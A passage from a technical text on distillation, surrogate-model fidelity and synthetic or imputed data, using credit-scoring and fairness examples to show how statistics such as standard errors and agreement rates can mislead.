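This calculation treats the network's score as free of noise, but the network learned from noisy outcomes too. If the network were a least-squares fit to the same borrowers and could express any card, fitting the card to its scores would give exactly the same card as fitting it to the repayment records. This is because projecting onto a plane and then onto a line within it gives the same point as projecting onto the line directly. Any benefit could instead come from additional cases labeled by the teacher, useful assumptions in the teacher, or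 the use of a tree as the student, since noisy labels can lead a tree to choose the wrong tests. TREPAN used additional cases and trained a tree, which may help explain its success on heart disease.

A teacher can also pass on the noise in recorded outcomes if it has already seen them. The teachers in *Distilling Tabular Foundation Models for Structured Health Data* (Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026) are large pretrained models that take in a table of patients with known outcomes each time they make a prediction. If the table includes the patient being scored, the prediction leans too confidently towards that patient's recorded outcome. Tanna and colleagues therefore divided the patients into five groups and had the teacher score each group using only the outcomes of the other four.

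They tested the method on 19 health data sets and measured success by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. On the 16 data sets with a yes-or-no outcome, LightGBM, a standard method that combines many small trees, averaged 0.853 when trained on the outcomes alone. It averaged 0.865 when trained on a mix weighted 70% toward labels from a teacher model called LimiX and 30% toward the true outcomes. Tuning might have closed some of this small gap, because LightGBM ran on fixed settings when trained on the outcomes alone. Small neural networks trained with teachers in the same way kept only about 90% of the teachers' AUC, did worse than the models trained without a teacher, and widened the gaps between demographic groups. None of the student models was interpretable, since even the tree-based ones had up to 300 trees.

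### Standard errors that leave out the outcomes

Statistical software prints a standard error beside each coefficient to show how far chance might have moved it. The software calculates it from the residuals, the differences between the labels and the fitted values. When the labels come from a teacher model, the residuals measure how far the fitted values are from the teacher's scores, not from the actual outcomes.

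For the card that includes the postcode, every residual is zero, so every standard error is zero too. The printout shows the false €100 charge as though it were known exactly. For the card with renting, the coefficient of 0.4 has a standard error of about 0.03 in a sample of 1,000 applicants, which makes it highly significant by any textbook test. If the lender instead fitted the card to actual losses, and these varied around their expected values by about €500, the standard error would be about 0.32 and the estimates would centre on zero, the correct value.

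Adding more teacher labels makes the misleading standard error smaller, even though nobody has observed any more loans. With a million labels, as many as BBVA used, the standard error on renting would fall below 0.001.

These standard errors are useful for a surrogate because they measure how precisely the fit estimates the best available approximation to the teacher. For a replacement, the lender would have to resample the repayment records many times, retrain the network and refit the card each time, and see how much the card's points vary. That variation would reflect the part of the network's error that is due to chance, but not any error that the network makes in every round.

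### Using the teacher to estimate the student's errors

The methods so far have the student imitate the teacher. In March 2026, Yamamoto and Wainwright proposed using the teacher to estimate the student's errors instead. They consider source cases, which have recorded outcomes, and target cases, which have none but are where the student has to perform well. For a lender, the source cases might be past borrowers at home and the target cases applicants in a new country.

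In the standard procedure, which they call student soft matching, the teacher trains on the source outcomes and scores the target cases, and the student then fits those scores. Their alternative, residual-as-teacher, works in a loop:

1. Start with any student and compare its predictions on the source cases with the recorded outcomes.
2. Train the teacher to predict the student's errors from the inputs.
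3. Use the teacher to estimate the student's errors on the target cases.
4. Subtract a fraction of the estimated errors from the student's predictions, and refit the student to the result.
5. Repeat until the student stops changing.

The student keeps its original form throughout, so a ten-line card would still have ten lines. A method like boosting, which also fits one model to another's errors, adds a new piece to the model in each round and soon makes it unreadable.

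The loop helps because the teacher's underestimation applies only to the error that remains after each round. Suppose the right answer is 10 and the teacher underestimates every pattern by half. A student that matches the teacher directly learns 5, no matter how much data there is. In the loop, the teacher estimates the student's remaining error instead. A student that starts at 0 is 10 too low, so the teacher estimates 5 and the student moves to 5. The student is then 5 too low, so the teacher estimates 2.5 and the student moves to 7.5, then 8.75, and so on towards 10.

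Yamamoto and Wainwright prove a version of this for kernel ridge regression, a method that predicts an outcome from those of similar cases and uses a penalty to hold down the size of the fitted function. Their theorem has several conditions:

- The teacher and the student both use this method, with the same measure of similarity and squared error as the loss.
- The student is able to express the true function.
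- The teacher's penalty stays fixed however much data arrives, while the student's penalty can take any value.
- The number of source outcomes, n, is above a threshold that depends on the teacher's penalty.

Under these conditions, they construct problems in which the expected squared error of matching never falls below a positive constant for the worst-case true function, regardless of the amount of data or the student penalty. On the same problems, the error of residual-as-teacher falls in proportion to n^(−2β/(2α+1)). The exponents α and β describe how quickly the finer components of the similarity measure shrink on the source and target cases. If both equal 1, a thousand times more data cuts the error by a factor of about 100. They also prove that no method using the same data has a faster worst-case rate.

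The theorem shows that such problems exist, not that matching fails on every data set. The constant depends on the teacher's penalty and is small when the penalty is small. Analysts usually reduce the penalty as they collect more data, so the result applies to a teacher with a persistent bias, not to one that stays well tuned.

In simulations, the error of matching levelled off while the error of residual-as-teacher kept falling. The same happened with small neural networks that the theorem doesn't cover. Yamamoto and Wainwright then tested both methods on 13,394 photographs of ten easily distinguished kinds of object. They made the teachers deliberately crude by passing 40 image features through a layer of only 4 or 16 units, and they pixelated or distorted the target photographs to five degrees of severity. Over 100 random splits of the data, matching did slightly better when the distortion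 was mild, and residual-as-teacher did better when it was severe. The student was a weighted sum, but a person couldn't have usefully read it, because its 40 inputs came from another neural network.

A lender could apply the method to a scorecard only if it had repayment records and could retrain the teacher on the card's errors. A lender that buys scores from an outside company can't retrain the teacher. The method also doesn't help if the false postcode effect comes from faulty repayment records, because it measures the card's errors against those same records.

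### Experiments on inherited bias

Most experiments on whether students inherit bias use neural networks as students. In an early example from 2022, Ojha and colleagues trained networks to classify gender using FairFace, a collection of photographs labelled by gender and by seven racial groups. The teacher trained on 24,000 images, 4,000 from each of six groups and none from the seventh, called Race 3. The student trained on 3,850 images, including 2,000 from Race 3, in proportions chosen so that it would perform about equally well on every group.

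When trained alone, the student was about equally accurate across groups. The teacher was more accurate on average but relatively poor on Race 3. When the student also learned from the teacher's probabilities, its accuracy rose for every group, but less for Race 3 than for the others. The training images were the same in both cases, so the new disparity came from the teacher's labels.

Students also inherit useful assumptions this way. In another test, Ojha and colleagues trained a teacher on images with altered colours until it gave the same answer for 92.5% of images after a colour change. The figure was 71.3% for a student trained alone, 74.0% for a student of an ordinary teacher, and 82.1% for a student of the colour-trained teacher, even though that student was not trained on altered images. Teachers can pass on some traits even through data that appear unrelated to those traits, which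 makes such inheritance hard to audit.

*Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri, October 2025) tested whether removing a bias from the teacher also keeps it out of the student. The experiments covered four families of neural network in five sizes each, two text and two image data sets, and eight methods for reducing bias, with three runs of each experiment. The biases were shortcuts. In one data set, for example, most waterbirds appear in front of water, so a network can do well by looking at the background. The hard test cases are those where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, such as a waterbird on land.

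The distilled students scored on average 5.1 points below their teachers on ordinary cases and 7.3 points below on hard ones, so distillation lost some of the protection against shortcuts. Cheng and colleagues also report a 12.7-point difference in the "spurious gap", the drop from ordinary to hard cases. A plain average of the same differences would widen the gap by only 2.2 points, so the 12.7 figure can't be one, and the first two figures are a safer guide.

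Smaller networks would probably lag behind larger ones anyway, so a better test of distillation compares students of the same size trained with and without a teacher. On average, the distilled students did 1.4 points better on ordinary cases and about the same on hard ones. Some individual effects were larger. With one combination of teacher and student size on the image data, the distilled student did 7.5 points worse on its weakest group than the same network trained alone. So on hard cases, a debiased teacher helped little at best and sometimes did harm.

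A likely reason is that ordinary training cases don't show what makes the teacher better. For a photograph of a waterbird on water, a teacher that relies on the bird and a teacher that relies on the background give nearly the same label, so the student has little basis for copying one rather than the other. This explanation fits the remedy that worked best. Training both networks on data where the shortcut was less reliable reduced the students' lag on hard cases from 7.3 to 5.4 points.

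Other studies suggest that a student can be less biased than its teacher. *Bridging Fairness and Environmental Sustainability in Natural Language Processing* (2022) reports that students inherit their teachers' biases, but that students with fewer layers are mostly less biased. *What is Left After Distillation?* (2024) found that a small language model could be fairer than the larger one that taught it, depending on how far the researchers had softened the teacher's probabilities. The advantage disappeared when the softening made the labels almost uniform. The postcode example allows for both results, since a student with fewer inputs has a smaller squared error than the network but treats some people worse.

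Distillation can also raise a model's average accuracy while lowering its accuracy on the classes it handles worst. In *Teacher's pet*, Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) trained image networks on ImageNet, which has 1,000 image classes. Learning from a teacher of the same design raised a network's average accuracy by 0.4 points but lowered accuracy on its ten worst classes by 2.6. They traced the loss to classes where the teacher was confidently wrong. On a smaller collection with few examples of some classes, they used each student as the teacher of the next. Accuracy on the ten worst classes fell from 3.0% without distillation to 0.9% after one round and zero after two, although average accuracy stayed about a point higher than at the start.

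To fix this, they relied less on the teacher and more on the true labels for classes where the teacher did badly on held-out images. Compared with ordinary distillation on the same kind of data, this raised average accuracy from 45.4% to 48.6%, and accuracy on the ten worst classes from 0.9% to 4.2%. A lender could do the same for a group of applicants, but only with enough repayment records to show that the network was wrong about that group.

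Lukasik and colleagues also ran the only experiment here in which the student was a readable type of model. They used census records of about 48,000 people to predict who earned at least $50,000 a year. The teacher was a forest of 500 decision trees, and the student was a single tree fitted to the forest's scores, with a small weight on the true labels. Because only 24% of the people were high earners, they measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on high earners and the accuracy on everyone else. It was 81.8% for the forest, 76.2% for a tree trained on the true labels alone and 79.3% for the distilled tree. Noise removal would produce this kind of gain. But the distilled tree could be 20 levels deep, enough for thousands of leaves, so in practice nobody could have read it.

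The gain in accuracy was uneven, with a rise of 7.4 points on high earners and a fall of 1.2 on everyone else. The paper highlights falls of 5.9 points for Asian men and 2.4 for Black women, but in its detailed results the first figure covers only Asian men with low incomes and the second only Black women with high incomes. Accuracy rose by 19.6 points for Asian men with high incomes. Among men, the distilled tree did better on high earners in every racial group and worse on low earners in all but one. Much of the change therefore looks like a general tendency to classify more men as high earners rather than a separate error for each race. Some groups were also tiny, so the largest fall, 66.7 points for Native American women with high incomes, could come from two mistakes among three people.

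These results compare the distilled tree with a tree trained on the true labels. They show that the forest's labels changed which people the tree misclassifies, but not whether the forest makes the same mistakes, because they don't include the forest's accuracy for each group.

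## What does high agreement with the opaque model prove?

Developers usually justify a surrogate by reporting its fidelity. Suppose the lender keeps its network, which refuses 3% of applicants, and wants a simple card to explain the decisions. A card that refuses nobody agrees with the network on 97% of applicants, so its fidelity is 97%, but it explains none of the refusals, which are the decisions people are most likely to ask about.

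Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ran into this problem in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, where they used the records of 20,427 law students, 95% of whom had passed the bar exam. Even well-tuned models trained on these records tended to predict failure for fewer than 1% of students, so a surrogate that predicted a pass for everyone would have had a fidelity above 99%. The researchers therefore repeated the records of students who had failed until the models trained on equal numbers of passes and failures.

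### Comparing a surrogate with a reference

Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, proposed a remedy borrowed from forecasting, which is to score the surrogate against a named reference predictor:

skill = 1 − (surrogate's disagreement with the model) / (reference's disagreement with the model)

Disagreement here is the average squared difference between two sets of outputs. A skill of 1 means a perfect match, 0 means no better than the reference, and a negative value means worse than the reference. With yes-or-no decisions, the squared difference is 1 for each mismatch and 0 otherwise. The card that refuses nobody, used as the reference, disagrees with the lender's network on 3% of applicants. A card with 98% fidelity disagrees on 2%, so its skill is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33.

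Burger designed the measure for local surrogates, which explain a model's behaviour around one case rather than everywhere. In a test on artificial data, a small neural network separated two classes of points, and Burger picked 50 places where its probability was between 0.49 and 0.51, meaning it was undecided. Around each place, Burger fitted a simple logistic model to the network's answers on 3,000 random points and tested it on 4,500 others. The reference always gave the network's average probability for that neighbourhood. The surrogates had an average skill of 0.742 over the whole neighbourhood but only 0.258 close to the point they were meant to explain. Only 4.3% of the test points lay that close, so the poor fit there hardly affected the overall score. At the points themselves, the surrogate's probability was off by 0.19 on average, so where the network gave 50%, the surrogate might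 give 31% or 69%.

The test cases can also be impossible. Burger took five numerical features from census records, including capital gains and losses, and added random noise to make new cases. About 73% of these had an impossible value, mostly a negative gain or loss. If a person has no gains and no losses, noise pushes each figure below zero half the time, so at least one goes negative three times in four. Preserving the correlations between features didn't help. A surrogate's fidelity on such cases would mostly measure how well it matches the opaque model on people who can't exist.

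Measured fidelity also depends on the metric. Balagopalan and colleagues fitted a small decision tree to a logistic regression that predicted deaths in intensive care, treating the regression as the opaque model. The tree's fidelity differed between men and women by 1.2 percentage points when measured as the share of matching predictions, and by 8.1 points when measured by AUC, which depends on how well the tree ranks patients by risk. The regression predicted survival for 96% of patients, so a tree could match most of its predictions by predicting survival for everyone, but it couldn't rank patients that way. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations, sorted their metrics into 41 groups, and found no consensus on which to use.

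### How wrong a surrogate can be about a group

Even a surrogate that beats a sensible reference can be badly wrong about a minority. If its overall fidelity is F, it disagrees with the model on a share 1 − F of all cases. Take a group that makes up a share p of the cases. In the worst case, every disagreement falls inside that group and goes the same way, with the surrogate approving people whom the model refuses. The surrogate then misstates the group's approval rate by

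(1 − F) / p

where that is below 1. At 95% fidelity and a group of 10%, this is 0.05/0.10, or 50 percentage points. The network might approve 30% of the group while the surrogate approves 80%.

| Overall fidelity | Group is 50% of cases | 20% | 10% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2 points | 5 points | 10 points | 20 points |
| 95% | 10 points | 25 points | 50 points | 100 points |
| 90% | 20 points | 50 points | 100 points | 100 points |

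The formula also gives an upper limit on the error in the gap between a minority's approval rate and everyone else's. Moving a disagreement out of the minority can't increase the maximum error, because each disagreement changes the larger group's rate by less.

Balagopalan and colleagues prove that a surrogate misstates the model's gap between two groups' average outputs by exactly the difference between the surrogate's average signed errors for the two groups. Within a group, errors in opposite directions cancel. If a surrogate wrongly approves five people in a group and wrongly refuses five others, its fidelity for that group suffers, but its approval rate still matches the model's. Equal fidelity for both groups doesn't guarantee that the surrogate gets the gap right. Suppose fidelity is 95% for both men and women, but all the errors for men are wrongful approvals and all the errors for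 women are wrongful refusals. The surrogate then misstates the gap between them by 10 percentage points.

### Measured gaps between groups

Balagopalan and colleagues measured how large these differences are in practice. They trained neural networks on four data sets, without race or sex as inputs, and fitted an additive model and a small decision tree to each network's predictions. They measured fidelity as the share of predictions that matched the network's. The table shows how many percentage points fidelity for the worst-served group fell below the average.

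| What the network predicted | Groups compared | Additive model | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Two sexes | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Passing the bar exam | Five racial groups | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| Death in intensive care | Two sexes | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Reoffending | Two racial groups | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Only the law student data set shows a large shortfall. It is also the only one with more than two groups, and the bound allows the most error in small groups. The tree's average error differed by a mean of 4.9 points between pairs of racial groups. By the theorem, the tree misstated the gaps in the network's predictions by the same amount.

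Local surrogates sometimes did worse. LIME, a popular example, explains one prediction at a time by fitting a linear model to the opaque model's outputs on random variations of the case. On the income data, its fidelity to the neural network differed by 20.6 points between men and women.

The largest group was the worst served in seven of 16 combinations of data, opaque model and readable surrogate, so the worst-served group was not reliably the minority. Balancing the groups in the surrogate's training data didn't consistently narrow the gaps between them. Using fewer features makes a surrogate easier to read, but it often widened the gaps, particularly for local surrogates.

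Balagopalan and colleagues also simulated an admissions officer who relies on the bar exam model and its explanations. With 60,000 applicants, unequal fidelity led to more than 200 wrong decisions. But the simulation takes its assumptions about how explanations affect people from an experiment on beer reviews. In that experiment, a good explanation made people slightly more likely to accept a correct prediction and slightly less likely to catch a wrong one, so the simulated harm depends on the model being right most of the time.

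Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, tested explanations that rank inputs by importance. They added noise to the inputs outside an explanation's top five and measured how much the model's output changed. A large change means the explanation left out something that mattered. In 11 of 36 combinations of data, model and explanation method, the size of the change differed significantly between the data set's two groups, and seven of the 11 involved neural networks. Chance alone would produce about two significant results in 36 tests, so the pattern is probably real, but most combinations showed no clear difference.

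In later simulations, *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) found larger fidelity gaps when groups had different inputs, when the same inputs predicted different outcomes for each group, and when relevant inputs were missing. The effects were stronger for neural networks than for linear models, probably because a network can learn a separate pattern for each group, while a simple surrogate has to approximate them all at once and will usually fit the larger group's pattern best. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) studies fidelity gaps in text, using pairs of sentences that differ only in words such as "she" and "he". It warns that if explanations are less faithful for one gender, people may rely on wrong outputs more often for that gender.

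Readers may not notice such faults. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review, describes an experiment by Lünich and Keller in which students rated simplified decision-tree explanations as fairer than complex ones, even when the decisions were equally biased.

### Faithful to the network, but worse at the task

A surrogate can match a network closely and still predict outcomes worse than a simple model that never involved the network. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, demonstrated this on medical insurance costs, using R² as the measure. R² is the share of the variation in one set of numbers that another set accounts for, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always giving the average. A linear surrogate had an R² of 0.92 against the network's predictions. Against actual costs, the results were:

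| Model | Trained on | R² against actual costs |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Actual costs | 0.87 |
| Linear model | Actual costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate | The network's predictions | 0.67 |

R² is a skill score in Burger's sense, with the average output as the reference, so the 0.92 already accounts for a baseline. Comparison with actual costs revealed the problem, and a better reference for scoring how well the model copied the network would not have revealed it.

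A surrogate can have high fidelity and still lose everything the network gained over a linear model. Suppose a linear pattern accounts for 78% of the variation in costs, an unrelated nonlinear pattern accounts for 9%, and the rest is chance. A network that learns both patterns perfectly has an R² of 0.87. The best linear surrogate reproduces only the linear pattern. Its fidelity to the network is 78/87, or about 0.90, but it predicts costs no better than a linear model trained directly on the costs.

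The surrogate falls below 0.78 only if it also picks up errors from the network, as the lender's card did with the false postcode effect. For example, if the network understates how fast costs rise with age, the surrogate will too. It then has some of the network's errors without the nonlinear patterns that made the network better.

However, inherited errors can't easily explain the whole drop to 0.67. If all the figures came from the same cases and both linear models were the best possible fits, the drop of 0.11 would be the part of the network's squared error that a linear formula could correct. The network's entire error is only 0.13, so a linear correction would raise its R² from 0.87 to 0.98. Training is unlikely to have left so much easily corrected error. Something else probably contributed, such as differences between the cases used for fitting and for scoring. Eshbaugh gives no margins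 of error for these figures, so they are better evidence that such a gap can occur than of its usual size.

A second experiment used California house prices. Eshbaugh trained the models on the middle 80% of the income range, then also tested them on the lowest and highest tenths. The errors below are typical differences between predicted and actual prices.

| Income range | Surrogate's fidelity (R²) | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
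|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.29 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

The surrogate was equally faithful to the network in the middle and at the top, but it was much less accurate than the network in the middle and more accurate at the top. This is probably because the network's flexible curve predicted well within the range of its training data and poorly beyond it, where a straight line strayed less. This is another example of the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. At the bottom of the range, fidelity fell by more than half, although the network remained fairly accurate. A lender that tests a surrogate on last year's applicants therefore can't assume it will be as faithful for a different kind of applicant.

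### Many surrogates for one model

If one surrogate agrees with a network on 95% of cases, others probably do too. Two such surrogates can disagree with each other on up to 10% of cases, because they may differ from the network on different cases. They can also reach the same decisions for different reasons. If older applicants have usually held their jobs for longer, a tree that tests age and a tree that tests years in the job may match the network equally well.

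In *Approximation Trees*, Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018) fitted a decision tree to the same random forest 100 times, changing only the made-up cases that the forest labelled. The trees agreed with the forest on about 95% of new cases on average. When each test in the tree could draw on at most 10,000 made-up cases, the 100 trees varied in which tests they used. With up to a million, all of them had the same structure, but their agreement with the forest hardly improved. Measuring agreement therefore gave almost no sign that the trees built from fewer cases were unstable as explanations.

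Trees are especially prone to this. If two tests are almost equally good at the top of a tree, a few cases can decide between them, and the choice affects every test below. Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, extended the check to rule lists and short formulas. To keep the chance that a fresh sample reverses the ranking of two candidates below a chosen level, the number of cases has to exceed

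2z²σ² / d²

Here d is the observed difference in their average disagreement with the teacher, σ² is the variance of that difference from case to case, and z is set by the chosen level (1.645 for 5%). Suppose one tree disagrees with the network on 5.0% of cases and another on 5.2%, and on 4% of cases exactly one of the two disagrees with it. Then σ² is about 0.04 and d is 0.002, so the lender needs about 54,000 cases. With half the difference, the lender would need four times as many.

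With a large enough sample, the procedure selects the same tree every time, but the second-best tree still describes the network almost as well. Repeatability therefore doesn't show that the selected tree is the only good explanation. The method also assumes the network is fixed, although retraining it on new data could change the tree again.

Burger found the same kind of instability in local surrogates for 250 people in census data. Shuffling features among the made-up cases changed which one had the largest weight in 16% to 20% of explanations. Even drawing a new sample in the same way changed it in 8%. The surrogates' disagreement with the model stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066 throughout.

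Surrogates with similar fidelity can also treat people differently. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji, 2026) found pairs of neural-network surrogates, trained on income data, that had similar fidelity but disagreed on up to 10% of people. Measures of fairness between racial groups also varied. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) found readable surrogates that agree closely with a model but show less than half its disparity between groups.

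This matters less when the tree replaces the opaque model. If the lender's staff use the tree to make decisions, it is the true account of how they decide, even if chance determined which of several good trees the lender got. *Approximation Trees* draws this distinction and adds that a tree meant to reveal something about the teacher has to be reproducible. If an applicant is told that the network refused them because of their age, they deserve to know whether another equally faithful tree would have attributed the refusal to their job history.

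### What fidelity does establish, and how to report it

High fidelity on a random sample of real applicants shows that the surrogate is a good guide to the network's decisions on similar applicants. At 95% fidelity, the surrogate's overall approval rate and accuracy are each within five points of the network's in that sample. The group bound becomes useful when fidelity is very high. At 99.9%, the surrogate's approval rate for a group that makes up 10% of the sample can differ from the network's by at most one point. Low fidelity is also informative. In one of Eshbaugh's tests, the network had learned a wavy curve almost perfectly, and a linear surrogate's fidelity was about zero, which correctly indicated that no straight line could explain the network.

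Fidelity can't establish that the network relies on the same inputs as the surrogate. A scorecard that penalizes renting may predict most of the decisions of a network that uses the postcode instead.

A useful report starts by saying which cases the developer tested, and that the surrogate was not fitted to them. Burger recommends scoring local surrogates both near the case in question and across its neighbourhood, and reporting separately how realistic the made-up cases are and how much the explanation changes with a new sample. Balagopalan and colleagues recommend calculating fidelity for each group and telling users about any gaps. The signs of the errors matter too, so the simplest solution is to publish the counts. For the invented lender, they might look like this:

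| | All applicants | Minority group | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Refused by the network | 300 | 100 | 200 |
| Refused by the card | 260 | 40 | 220 |
| Refused by both | 180 | 35 | 145 |
| Fidelity | 98.0% | 93.0% | 98.6% |
| Skill, compared with refusing nobody | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

The headline figure would be 98% agreement, but the card misses 120 of the network's 300 refusals, and more than half of those misses are in the minority group. The network refuses 10% of that group and 2.2% of everyone else, a gap of 7.8 points. The card's gap is only 1.6 points, so a regulator who read the card without the table of counts would greatly underestimate the network's gap.

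Sample size limits how precisely a lender can measure fidelity within each group. With 1,000 test cases, a fidelity of 95% has a margin of error of about 1.4 points. For a group with 100 of those cases, the margin is about 4.3 points, and a smaller group may need a sample of its own. This sample is easier to get than repayment records because the network can immediately score past applicants from the group, including those the lender refused.

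## What do synthetic records and filled-in values carry over?

BBVA used an opaque model only to label its artificial applicants. In a synthetic table, a model produces every value, including the outcome. Hospitals and banks make such tables to share data without exposing the people in them. A student trained on a synthetic table can learn only the patterns that the model kept or added by mistake.

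### How a generator makes a table

A generator is a model that is fitted to real records and can produce new ones. One common type fits the distribution of the first column, then fits a model for each later column that predicts it from the columns before it. To make an artificial borrower, it draws an age, then an income that is plausible for that age, then an outcome that is plausible for both. A generative adversarial network learns all the columns together. One neural network produces records, a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones, and training adjusts the first until the second often misclassifies them.

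*tidysynthesis* (2026), which presents software for generating synthetic records, describes an unavoidable trade-off between privacy and usefulness. A generator that fits the real records more closely preserves more of their patterns but may reveal private facts about people.

Suppose a table has two yes-or-no features, A and B. Each is present in half the cases, independently of the other, and the outcome occurs when exactly one of them is present. The outcome then occurs in half the cases with A and half the cases without it, and the same is true for B, so any two of the three columns look unrelated. A generator that keeps only the relations between pairs of columns will therefore make the outcome random.

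| A | B | Share of records | Outcome rate in real records | Outcome rate in synthetic records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 25% | 0% | 50% |
| Yes | No | 25% | 100% | 50% |
| No | Yes | 25% | 100% | 50% |
| Yes | Yes | 25% | 0% | 50% |

A decision tree with two levels can classify every real record correctly, but no tree can get more than about half of new synthetic records right. An analyst who trains a tree on the synthetic table and removes the useless branches will be left with no tests, and may conclude that A and B don't matter. Ordinary tree-building algorithms can miss this pattern in real data too, because neither feature helps as a first test. An algorithm that looks two tests ahead would find the pattern in the real table, but the synthetic table doesn't contain it.

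Some generators in use have this limitation. Decruyenaere and colleagues (2023), in *The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal*, tested one based on the Chow-Liu algorithm, which lets each column depend directly on at most one other. They tuned other generators with a quality score that compares the real and synthetic tables one column at a time and averages the results. In the example above, a generator that lost the whole pattern would get a perfect score, because every column would still be half "yes" and half "no".

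Testing on real data only partly solves this problem. The empty tree would be right about half the time on real records too, which shows that it is useless but not that a better tree exists. To find that out, someone with access to the real records would have to train a second tree on them and compare the two. Testing on real data is better at catching patterns that the generator added, because a tree that relies on a false pattern will do worse on real records than on synthetic ones.

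### Effects that vanish and errors that look small

Decruyenaere and colleagues simulated patients with known effects of age and therapy on the risk of death. They trained each generator on samples of 50 to 5,000 patients, repeated this 200 times per sample size, and each time made as many synthetic patients as the sample contained. The table shows how far the estimated effects were from the true effects, on average, with 5,000 patients.

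| Generator | Effect of age | Effect of therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Synthpop (column-by-column regressions) | +2% | −3% |
| Bayesian network | −58% | −55% |
| CTGAN (adversarial network for tables) | −98% | −101% |

A scorecard fitted to CTGAN's patients would give almost no points for age or therapy. The errors were about as large with 50 patients, so more data didn't help. The comparison is somewhat unfair to CTGAN, because the researchers told the other two generators which variables depended on which. But even with that help, the Bayesian network lost more than half of both effects, which the researchers attribute to how it divided age into bins.

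Synthetic tables also make estimates look more certain than they are. A sample of n real people differs by chance from the population, and m synthetic people differ by chance from the model fitted to that sample. The usual standard error counts only the second difference. A correction that Raab and colleagues proposed in 2016 accounts for both:

corrected standard error = usual standard error × √(1 + m/n)

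The correction multiplies the standard error by about 1.4 when there are equal numbers of real and synthetic people, and by 3.3 when there are ten times as many synthetic people. As with a teacher's labels, generating more rows shrinks the usual standard error without adding evidence.

The correction assumes that the generator's errors shrink as fast as those of an ordinary statistical estimate, but deep networks' errors shrink more slowly. Decruyenaere and colleagues showed this using census records of 45,222 people. They drew samples of 5,000 and made a synthetic table from each. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value 95% of the time.

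| Table | Average age: usual interval | Corrected | Effect of age on income: usual interval | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real sample | 95.5% | – | 98.0% | – |
| Synthpop | 83.5% | 95.0% | 70.5% | 87.0% |
| CTGAN, default settings | 12.2% | 13.2% | 59.4% | 77.2% |

Intervals that are too narrow lead to false positives. In the simulation with 5,000 patients, the usual standard error for average age in CTGAN's tables was 79% too small. If the estimates are roughly normally distributed, a test designed to give a false positive 5% of the time would give one about two-thirds of the time. With 50 patients, the standard error was 46% too small, so false positives would have been more common in the larger study.

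Later work tries to measure the error in synthetic data against real data instead of assuming a formula for it. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) proposes comparing the conclusions from real and synthetic data on past tasks, and using the differences to widen the intervals on a new one. This works if the new task resembles the past ones. *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (2025) combines a real sample with a synthetic one and limits the damage if the synthetic one is bad. If the analyst accepts a 5% false positive rate and allows up to 5 percentage points more for using synthetic data, the rate stays below 10% however bad the synthetic data are.

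### What happens to small groups

Some generators protect privacy by adding random noise during training, so that no single person's record has much influence. The noise tends to affect small groups most, because they have few records. *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects* (2021) compared three such generators. PrivBayes narrowed the gap in size between large and small groups, PATE-GAN widened it, and DP-WGAN did some of each. These distortions grew when privacy protection was stronger and when group sizes were more unequal.

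With a class imbalance of 0.1, PATE-GAN failed to learn one of the classes, even under weak privacy settings. Under strong privacy settings, it greatly exaggerated correlations between columns that were only weakly related in the real data. A lender with as few defaulters as FICO's home equity portfolio could get a synthetic table with no defaulters, or a scorecard that gives points for a correlation that barely exists in the real data.

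### Filling in the gaps

More often, the records are real but some values are missing. *SMART*, a paper on incomplete credit data, reports that 45% of the data sets in a widely used public collection have gaps, and that credit modellers often use simple fixes, such as filling each gap with the column's average.

Suppose 60 out of 100 applicants state their income, and these incomes have a standard deviation of €10,000. The standard error of the average is €10,000/√60, or about €1,290. If the lender fills the other 40 gaps with the average, the column has more entries and less spread, and the software calculates a standard error of about €775. This is 40% too small because the software treats 40 copies of the same estimate as 40 people's incomes. A neural network might estimate the missing incomes better, but the table would still record its estimates as if the applicants had stated them.

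Multiple imputation, which the statistician Donald Rubin introduced in the 1970s, fills each gap several times with different random draws from the imputation model. The analyst fits the scorecard to each completed table, averages the coefficients, and calculates the variance of each one as

T = W + (1 + 1/M) × B

W is the average squared standard error within the tables, B is the variance of the coefficient between them, and M is the number of tables. If M = 5, W = 0.04 and B = 0.05, the total variance is 0.10, so the standard error rises from 0.20 to 0.32. But B captures only the uncertainty that the imputation model includes in its draws. If the model consistently underestimates self-employed people's incomes, all five tables will contain the same error.

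### When the imputer and the analyst assume different things

In 1994, the statistician Xiao-Li Meng used the term "uncongeniality" for a mismatch between the assumptions behind an imputation and those behind the later analysis. Suppose 40% of incomes are missing at random, and the imputer fills them with random draws from the reported incomes, ignoring who repaid. The filled-in incomes then have no relation to repayment. If income is the card's only input, least squares will give it only 60% of the weight it should have. *Multiple imputation in data that grow over time* (2019) describes how leaving a variable out of the imputation weakens its measured relationship with the incomplete variable and makes confidence intervals too narrow, so they contain the true value less often than they should.

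If the lender will fill in new applicants' incomes the same way, the lower weight may be right for prediction, because the filled-in column is less informative. But a reader of the card is likely to take the weight as a description of how income relates to repayment, and that description is wrong.

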